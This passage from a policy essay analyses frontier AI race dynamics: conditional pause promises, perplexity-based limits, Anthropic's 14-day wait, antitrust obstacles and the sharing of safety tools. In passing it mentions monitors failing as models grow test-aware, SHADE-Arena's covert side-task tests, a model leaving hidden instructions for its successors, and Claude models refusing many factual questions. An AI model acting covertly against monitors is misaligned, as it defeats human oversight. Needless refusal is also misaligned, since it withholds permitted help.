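OpenAI's 2025 clause came with four restrictions. Before lowering its requirements, the company would confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The announcement is valuable because outsiders could challenge the adjustment. The test of overall risk is weaker, because one more dangerous system adds proportionally less risk when others already exist. Anthropic's exception of October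 2024 had used this reasoning, relying on the company's own contribution to the danger being small.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company did so to avoid slowing its development. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports.

A company that will pause only if it is well ahead has no obligation to pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. If two companies are level and both have this rule, neither has to stop, even if each believes its next model is dangerous and would stop if the other did. A promise to pause if the rival also paused would have addressed the same worry about losing, and would still have worked in a tie.

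The rule does not prevent Anthropic from doing more. For example, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay when OpenAI and Google were close behind. But rivals cannot plan around precautions that a company has not promised to take.

### When a condition spreads laxity

Promises that depend on rivals can lower safety standards as well as raise them. Suppose three developers test their models for eight, six and two weeks. The first two have each promised only to test for at least two weeks longer than their least careful rival. Both can cut their testing to four weeks and still claim to be more careful than the third. The least careful company would then have set the standard for the others without persuading them that two weeks is enough.

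Now suppose the first two keep their eight and six weeks as a minimum, and each promises to add four more if the other does. If the third developer refuses to join, the first two are no worse off than before. A leader should therefore keep its basic precautions whatever its rivals do, and make only its promises of extra precautions depend on them. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's exceptions instead let a company do less when a rival does less.

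Some allowance for rivals is still reasonable. If a foreign government has already published the weights of an equally capable model, guarding one's own weights at enormous expense protects nobody. But this justifies dropping only the precautions that a rival's release has made useless. Testing one's own model for flaws is still useful, because those flaws are no less dangerous when a rival is careless.

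### The call for a way to slow down

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in 2023 that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, with the backing of an international body that could inspect systems. Three years later, the company had no such limit in place. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June 2026, a few days after Anthropic's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

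At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints it with 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the tools to slow the whole frontier do not exist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

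That restraint helped the letter attract senior people, including Amodei and Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But support was uneven. By one count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and Google DeepMind, and thezvi noted that xAI was missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter badly understated the danger.

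The letter is good evidence that many insiders fear a race they can't leave on their own, but weaker evidence that their employers would accept a limit. The signatories wanted only to prepare, so a company could support them without hurting its products.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted laws, but thought the companies should start on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis has also called for a standards body for the industry. Such a body could revise a threshold faster than a legislature and more impartially than a company, if the companies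 did not choose its members.

### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki proposed a specific trigger on 22 November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Lower is better. A model that considers ten tokens equally likely to come next has a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicts the next token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so the third column below converts its figures back to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

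| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely candidates | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they pass it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out. He expects these monitors to work less well as models improve and become more aware of being tested. He also thinks AI could produce a burst of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

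Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it before turning a model into a product, and it can still distinguish between models that get full marks on benchmarks. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this last point in a personal capacity.

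The largest weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built its reasoning models without reaching it. Altman and his colleagues want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and any limit would have to rely heavily on those.

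Companies also have no common way to measure it. OpenAI reported results on its internal code, and another developer's model might do worse on that code but be equally capable elsewhere. In one encouraging case, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supports the effort but says different companies' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

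Even with a perfect measurement, companies would not know where to put the limit. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear next. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach either, and close to that minimum a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability. Companies would therefore have to set the limit well before the level at which they expect trouble. Three or four companies in an agreement could test one another's models on the same secret texts. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, which is too pessimistic for an agreement that small.

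Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that superintelligence should never exceed human abilities by more than an agreed margin, which could grow as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. They complained that OpenAI was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

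They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but nobody can test it until OpenAI names a point at which it would stop. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). So far, OpenAI has partly specified what would trigger a response and outlined what that response would be.

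### Fourteen days, or ninety

Amodei published his second essay on the same day, and it focused on recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic trains a new model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model to research more capable successors. During the wait, it can use the model for safety, alignment and security work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

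The wait slows development only by as much as the new model would have sped it up, since researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose a company trains a better model every 60 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the one before. With a 14-day wait, the company would lose about 4% of the progress it would have made in those 60 days, and with a 60-day wait, about 17%. If each new model doubled the speed of research, it would lose about 12% and 50%. The rule therefore has little effect while AI is only moderately helpful and, as it should, a much larger one if self-improvement takes off.

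A wait also gives people time to notice that a model is untrustworthy before it influences its successor, which might matter more than the lost speed. But two weeks is not long to find something like the hidden instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol left for its successors.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't see whether Anthropic follows the rule, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. A law would not solve the second problem, because some work, such as a better method for training models to follow instructions, makes models both safer and more useful. It is also hard to decide which improvements should start a wait. A company can advance in many small steps if small improvements are exempt, but if every improvement starts a new wait, it has a reason to make fewer and larger jumps, which are harder to test for.

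Amodei's other principles would fill more of the gaps in voluntary rules. UA.News explains that companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and that government agencies or licensed auditors would test the model, which could lead to a ban on its release. Another rule would either cap the computing power companies use to increase capabilities or forbid them to exceed a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second version, a shared threshold with the force of law, and would let an agency set the exact levels.

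| Agreement or proposal | Trigger | Response | Check | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company's own threshold | No development or deployment | No outside inspector | None set |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other tests, at a level still to be agreed | Wait for better monitoring | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | A new model that advances the frontier | No use in research on more capable models | Anthropic, possibly with evaluators | None set |
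| Amodei's proposed law | Levels set by an agency | Required safeguards and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Agencies, auditors and embedded evaluators | Possible ban on release |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a simpler threshold, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies would have no reason to argue about what evidence justifies going further, but the ban would still need a measurable definition of superintelligence.

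### Antitrust law

Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The obvious obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to develop their products more slowly is close to what the act is meant to prevent. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties.

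Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

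Regulators have also acted against agreements about technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies to hold back dangerous technology would differ from this one, which held back a protection, but the companies might have to prove the danger in court afterward. American law lets a successful private plaintiff collect three times its losses.

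The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A common test for biological weapons skills is easier to defend than a joint halt, because it gives buyers useful information and leaves companies free to compete. A company that waits 14 days on its own has made no agreement. The law is less clear about a public promise that depends on what rivals do. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had described to investors how the company would stop cutting prices if its only rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. Promises about safety are very different from promises about prices, but a lawyer would still advise a chief executive to word a safety promise carefully.

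The safest solution is for government to set the limit. Companies can generally lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules, and when they all obey it they don't need an agreement with each other. Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

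### The White House Accord and existing law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the Accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman says the companies also agreed to develop common standards, for which perplexity might be useful.

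The Accord brought in xAI and Meta, which had done less than the other developers, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its signatories also did not agree on a capability level at which they would all stop, so a company could honour the Accord fully and still race. The Accord does not exempt them from antitrust law either, although a court might view standards more favourably if the government had encouraged them.

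Existing laws bind more firmly but let companies set the thresholds. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that earns tens of billions. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

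These laws improve on Seoul by giving every large developer the same duty to have a policy and making that policy riskier to ignore. But a company that faces a penalty for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less, and it can easily do so by adding an exception for careless rivals. Only a threshold that somebody else sets removes this incentive.

### Rules written by the leaders

A leader that helps write the rules may write them to keep its rivals out, which economists call regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argues that established companies can afford large legal teams and would use rules for frontier developers to shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker reports that he also thinks Amodei has given no thought to controlling the officials who would hold power over AI. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of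 seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear.

Some evidence supports the objection. In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Even Altman has said that some people may be using real dangers, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few hands. Inc. Russia reports that he thought the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude.

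Anthropic can reply that its proposals would mostly bind companies like itself. Its framework of June 2026 covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A startup like Argil would be exempt. The rules could still hurt a company that barely qualifies, because it would have to pay for audits and risk reports with a much smaller income than Anthropic's. For example, a fixed cost of $20 million a year is 4% of $500 million but 0.04% of $50 billion.

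The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a different reply, which UA.News summarises. He says capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are suspicious of the industry. That makes capture less likely at the start. His argument is less reassuring about technical details, such as how to measure perplexity, because few outsiders will follow them and regulators will need the companies' help with them.

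A capability threshold can protect the leader even if nobody intends it to. If the limit is just beyond the leader's current model, the leader keeps its customers and reputation while everyone waits. A follower can catch up technically but may find that customers have already settled on a supplier. But a halt at a common line is also the only arrangement that guarantees a follower will catch up, and the leader loses its technical lead, the advantage it values most. Whether a limit favours the leader depends on how long it lasts and what companies are allowed to do in the meantime.

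Chinese critics make the same objection about countries. Alberto reports that the *Global Times* wrote that Amodei wanted to use "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" against China and to exclude it from the global governance of AI. The criticism serves China's interests because China is behind, but Amodei's proposals give it some support. He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips. His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits among themselves, so China would then face standards it had no part in writing.

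Amodei has welcomed the hotline that the American and Chinese governments set up for reporting AI incidents, but he does not accept that safety talks require ending export controls. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while restricting trade in technology. But a Chinese developer has little reason to stop at a shared threshold if it expects American companies to use the pause to strengthen their lead. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow.

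The best answer to both groups of critics would be to let followers help choose the threshold, publish the measurement method, and have people who work for none of the companies judge compliance. A leader that wants its rivals to accept a limit has a practical reason to agree, because a conditional promise requires trust, and that trust is hard to get from companies that believe the rules exist to keep them behind.

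## Making safety cheaper for rivals and losing less costly

A leader can make its followers safer without slowing down. It can reduce the resources they need for safety by giving them methods, tools and warnings that they would otherwise have to produce themselves. It can also reduce how much they lose by coming second, so they have less reason to cut corners.

### Methods and tools

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two results is better. They wanted systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their own chatbots.

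Amodei argues that rivals can adopt a company's safety innovations once it publishes them, and they did adopt this method. But the method also made models much better at following instructions, which gave developers a commercial reason to use it. It helped make possible the ChatGPT release that caused Google to rush. Rivals have less reason to adopt a method that only makes a model safer.

Test tools are a harder case, because testing alone does not improve a product. In August 2025, Anthropic said it was working to release several of its own, including SHADE-Arena and an auditing agent. SHADE-Arena tests whether an AI agent can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The auditing agent is a model that plays users in thousands of simulated conversations and looks for bad behaviour. Anthropic published an auditing agent called Petri that October, and Britain's AI Security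 Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The institute is a government tester, and there is much less public evidence that rival developers use these tools. A developer that uses them saves the months it would take to build its own, but it still has to run the tests and fix the problems it finds. A published test also becomes less useful if it ends up in the training data of later models.

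### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with the tests they had developed for their own. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results on 27 August.

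Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and both found weaknesses. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, usually without needing a pretext, while the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at keeping instructions secret, but that users could get around their safeguards more easily than o3's. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

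It is hard to tell whether the exchange made anyone's models safer. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5 was better at resisting misuse and flattered users less. But GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the tests, so most of the work on it must have preceded them. Bowman and colleagues say that Anthropic learned about its models' limitations and improved its tools, but this, like OpenAI's account, is a company's description of its own conduct.

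The companies also gave up little. They tested models that were already on sale, so the tests could not prevent a dangerous release, and Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The companies do not appear to have run a second round. Difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, though it wanted more standardized software for them.

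### The Frontier Model Forum

Since July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, has offered companies a permanent channel for this kind of help. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, its executive director named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members (Meserole, 2026).

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The flaws include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

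A collection of jailbreaks is good to share with a rival because it saves the rival the work of finding them and does little to help it build a more capable model. Sharing a warning about a new capability is riskier, because the rival also learns from it what it could soon achieve.

Outsiders cannot judge how much companies share or what they do with it. A comment in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see whether or how the Forum enforces it. The comment also suggests that companies might privately share research they would be embarrassed to publish. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. Neither xAI nor any Chinese company belongs to the Forum.

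### Musk's proposal for peer review

In July 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and give one another access to each new model for a week or two before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company failed to work on a problem that others had found. This would go well beyond the Forum, whose members do not share unreleased models.

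Rivals would be well qualified to review a model because they have the staff, the computers and their own tests, and may already have encountered the same problem. A follower would get an expert review that it could not afford to buy.

Companies reviewing their rivals' models would also have bad incentives. A reviewer could exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor, or overlook one in the hope that the competitor would return the favor. It would learn how capable a rival's next model is before customers did, and could use that model's answers to train its own. The workload could also be heavy. If five companies each released one model a month and all reviewed one another's, each would have to do four reviews a month.

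Musk said the reviews should start immediately, and Business Standard reports that he shared the proposal again in September when he backed Amodei's call to slow down. But that autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators rather than each other. Hassabis had proposed a body that would avoid some of the conflicts of interest. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes an industry-funded organisation that would see models up to 30 days before release and would be modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would take part voluntarily at first.

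### When cheaper safety buys more speed

Some researchers call what a developer gives up for safety a safety tax. When a follower's safety tax falls, it can become safer at the same speed, or it can go faster while taking the same risk as before. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competition can completely cancel out a safety breakthrough. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster to reach a certain level of performance, and a new method halves the risk at that level. If the company can now build a stronger system at the old 10% risk, it may do so for fear that a rival will, and end up no safer.

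When safety becomes cheaper, a company already at its maximum performance can't use the savings to improve performance further, so it becomes safer. In the model, small cost reductions may therefore have no benefit until safety is cheap enough for companies to reach that maximum. Total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice.

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, safety improvements can also raise risk, but they start to help sooner when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already, so making that version safer cannot tempt them to choose a more dangerous one.

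Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, wrote out the tradeoff in equations. Each company divides its computing power between safety and performance:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how good the methods for safety and performance are, respectively. The exponents α and β measure how much extra computing power helps. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety.

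Jensen and colleagues studied cheaper computing power, which a company can use for either purpose. They found that when two identical companies pay less for it, the risk falls only if θ is less than α/β. They checked this by computer for many cases but did not prove it. If α and β are both 0.5, θ must be below 1. The table shows why, using companies that each start with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) and then double their computing power for both purposes.

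| θ | Odds of safety are multiplied by | Each company's chance of avoiding disaster | Chance that neither causes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 91.5% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 88.3% | 78.0% |

A published safety method, unlike cheap computing power, raises only A. If A doubles and a company spends as much on safety as before, its risk falls unless performance^θ also doubles. Canceling the improvement would take twice the performance if θ is 1, but only a 41% increase if θ is 2.

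Solving the same equations shows how much of the improvement two identical companies would keep. Suppose θ is 1 and each company would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth. Each again starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so the total risk is 19%. If A doubled and neither company changed its spending, the total risk would fall to about 10%. But each company now gains by shifting computing power from safety to performance. In the new equilibrium, they use 23% less computing power for safety, their systems perform 23% better, and the total risk is about 14%. Competition cancels roughly two fifths of the improvement, but publishing the method was still worthwhile.

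We don't know the real value of θ, and it may change as AI improves. A leader can still choose help that is hard to convert into speed, such as tests, warnings and jailbreaks rather than computing power or training methods. In Jensen and colleagues' model, when safety gets much harder as performance improves, giving the weaker company cheap computing power is particularly unhelpful, because it makes the contest closer and leads both sides to take more risk. Helping a company that is only slightly more careful than its rival can also backfire, because the rival may cut corners to keep up.

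A leader can also attach conditions to a discount. Jensen suggests in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that a discount only for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a discount for everyone. A company that spent its savings on speed and failed the audit would then lose the discount.

### Volvo's seat belt

In 1959, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other carmakers use the patent for free. Its rivals got a tested design, while Volvo kept selling cars and gained a reputation for safety. A leading AI developer that publishes a safety method hopes for a similar result.

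Free access to the seat belt design was not enough to get people to use it. American regulators required belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1983 only about 14% of drivers wore them. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them. Other states followed, and more than 90% of Americans in front seats now wear belts. Even if AI safety methods become cheaper, it may take laws or audits to get every developer to use them.

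AI safeguards differ from Volvo's seat belt in several ways. Unlike a seat belt, many AI safeguards protect strangers rather than the buyer. A belt from 1959 would still work in a modern car, but a method for monitoring today's AI models may fail on the next generation. Drivers may go a little faster because they feel safe, but they do not usually compete with each other as AI developers do. Some AI safety methods also make models more capable, whereas Volvo's design did not help its rivals build faster cars.

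### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Developers hurry because they fear losing, and making safety cheaper does not remove that fear. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI addressed it by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

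The promise was most useful to a leader with OpenAI close behind it. Such a leader could spend the final months on safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But the leader could not count on OpenAI's help, because OpenAI would decide whether the leader was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The promise could also speed up the earlier part of the race, because the first company to qualify would lose a strong competitor and gain its help.

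It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 do not mention it. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in late June, and OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. A rival would be unwise to rely on the promise, because OpenAI now has investors who expect it to compete, and antitrust authorities might object if two of the largest developers joined forces.

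A leader could offer the other half of this bargain by saying in advance what it would give a rival that joined it, such as seats on a safety board and a share of the profits. The rival's researchers would then have less to lose by stopping.

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if they ever become enormous, measured as a share of the world economy. In one example, the company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%.

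If the world economy produced $120 trillion a year, payments would begin at a profit of $120 billion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion. Frontier developers with revenues in the tens of billions would owe nothing yet, so the promise should be easy to make, but none is known to have signed it. OpenAI introduced a similar rule in 2019, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and gave anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit in October 2025, when it gave investors ordinary shares and the nonprofit a stake of about 26%.

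A windfall clause would do little to reassure a rival company, because the money would go to the public, not the rival's shareholders. It might matter more to governments, which could otherwise fear that another country's company would take all the gains, and to employees who care how the benefits are shared.

To reassure its rival directly, a company would have to share the prize with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2. If both sides agreed to give the loser 20% of the prize, losing would be worth a quarter as much as winning, and the leader could raise its safety level only to about 0.27. If the loser received 40%, the leader could raise it to 0.6. Small shares therefore raise safety only slightly, and a company that expects to win is unlikely to offer a large one.

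### Wider access

Companies can also make losing less damaging by letting everyone use what the winner builds. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) says it will resist the concentration of power in a few hands and wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life". Desmarais quotes Altman as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

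These principles are still in effect, but they don't specify when OpenAI must share or how much, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken them. Access that the winner can withdraw also does little to reassure a rival. Anthropic, for instance, refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which gives those companies more reason to build their own models.

A leader could instead offer rivals secure access to its technology in exchange for restraint. Jensen and colleagues describe a paper in which Stafford and Trager develop this idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In their model, the leader benefits from sharing some of its technology with a follower that leaves the race, if the two are not too close in capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were probably too close in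 late 2026 to make such a deal with one another. A developer much further behind might accept one if a long contract prevented the leader from cutting off its access after it stopped building its own models.

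## What it costs a leader to slow down alone

A leader that needs more time for safety can take it without making a deal with anyone. It then loses part of its lead, and how much depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

### How a delay uses up a lead

Suppose the leader is 12 weeks ahead and delays its next model by six weeks. If its nearest rival doesn't slow down, the leader loses half its lead. If the rival delays by three weeks, the leader loses a quarter of its lead. If the rival also delays by six weeks, the leader keeps its full lead and both companies have six more weeks for safety work.

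lead spent = delay × (1 − the share of the delay that the rival matches)

When there are several rivals, how much of its lead a leader loses by slowing down depends on which rival is closest afterwards. Suppose the leader delays by six weeks. The nearest rival, 12 weeks behind, delays by the same amount, but a second rival, 16 weeks behind, doesn't delay at all. The second rival is then only 10 weeks behind, so the leader's lead shrinks by two weeks even though the first rival cooperated fully.

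How much the leader loses also depends on what it delays. If it keeps a finished model from customers, it loses sales, but its own researchers can go on using the model. If it restricts its researchers too, its research slows down. If it postpones pretraining, the next model comes later, though it can recover some of that time by running smaller experiments in the meantime. A six-week delay may therefore shorten its lead by four weeks or less.

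*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers it can no longer show its models are safe. Anthropic's safety policy would then require it to delay until there is a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or until the lead has run out. In the scenario, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, or $84 billion over six weeks. Those figures are guesses, but the scenario also raises a more general worry, that a company under such pressure would try the cheapest fixes first.

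### When delay lowers the total risk

A delay makes the leader's system safer but gives a less careful follower a chance to finish first. The invented numbers below show how to weigh the added safety against that risk.

Without a delay, the leader wins and its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. With a delay, that chance falls to 6%. But the follower may overtake, and its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If x is the added chance of being overtaken, the total risk with a delay is:

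6% × (1 − x) + 20% × x = 6% + 14% × x

This is below 10% as long as x is less than 4/14, or about 29%. In general, delay lowers the total risk if

x < (leader's risk without delay − leader's risk with delay) ÷ (follower's risk − leader's risk with delay)

| Leader's risk without delay | Leader's risk with delay | Follower's risk | Delay helps if the added chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|---|---|
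| 10% | 6% | 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% | 67% |

A delay is rarely worth the risk if it hardly improves safety, but it is almost always worthwhile if the follower is nearly as careful as the leader. The third row shows that a company can talk itself out of waiting just by believing that its rival's risk is 50% rather than 20%, and nobody can measure either figure.

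The limit is a little lower if the leader might lose even without a delay. If that chance is 25%, the leader in the first row can accept an increase of 21 percentage points instead of 29.

A delay can pass the test and still be the wrong length. Suppose three weeks of extra work would cut the leader's risk to 7% but carry a 5% chance of being overtaken, while six weeks would cut it to 6% but carry a 15% chance. The total risk is 7.65% after three weeks and 8.1% after six. Both are below 10%, but the leader should stop after three weeks.

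The leader is "overtaken" here only if the follower's system decides the outcome in place of the leader's. A month in second place on a benchmark does not count. If both companies will release their systems regardless of who goes first, and either system can independently cause a disaster, the total risk is 28% without the delay and about 25% with it. The delay could then increase the total risk only by making the follower less careful. The follower's own risk would have to rise from 20% to more than 23% to cancel the benefit, so whether the delay helps depends on how rivals respond.

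### Cutting emissions alone

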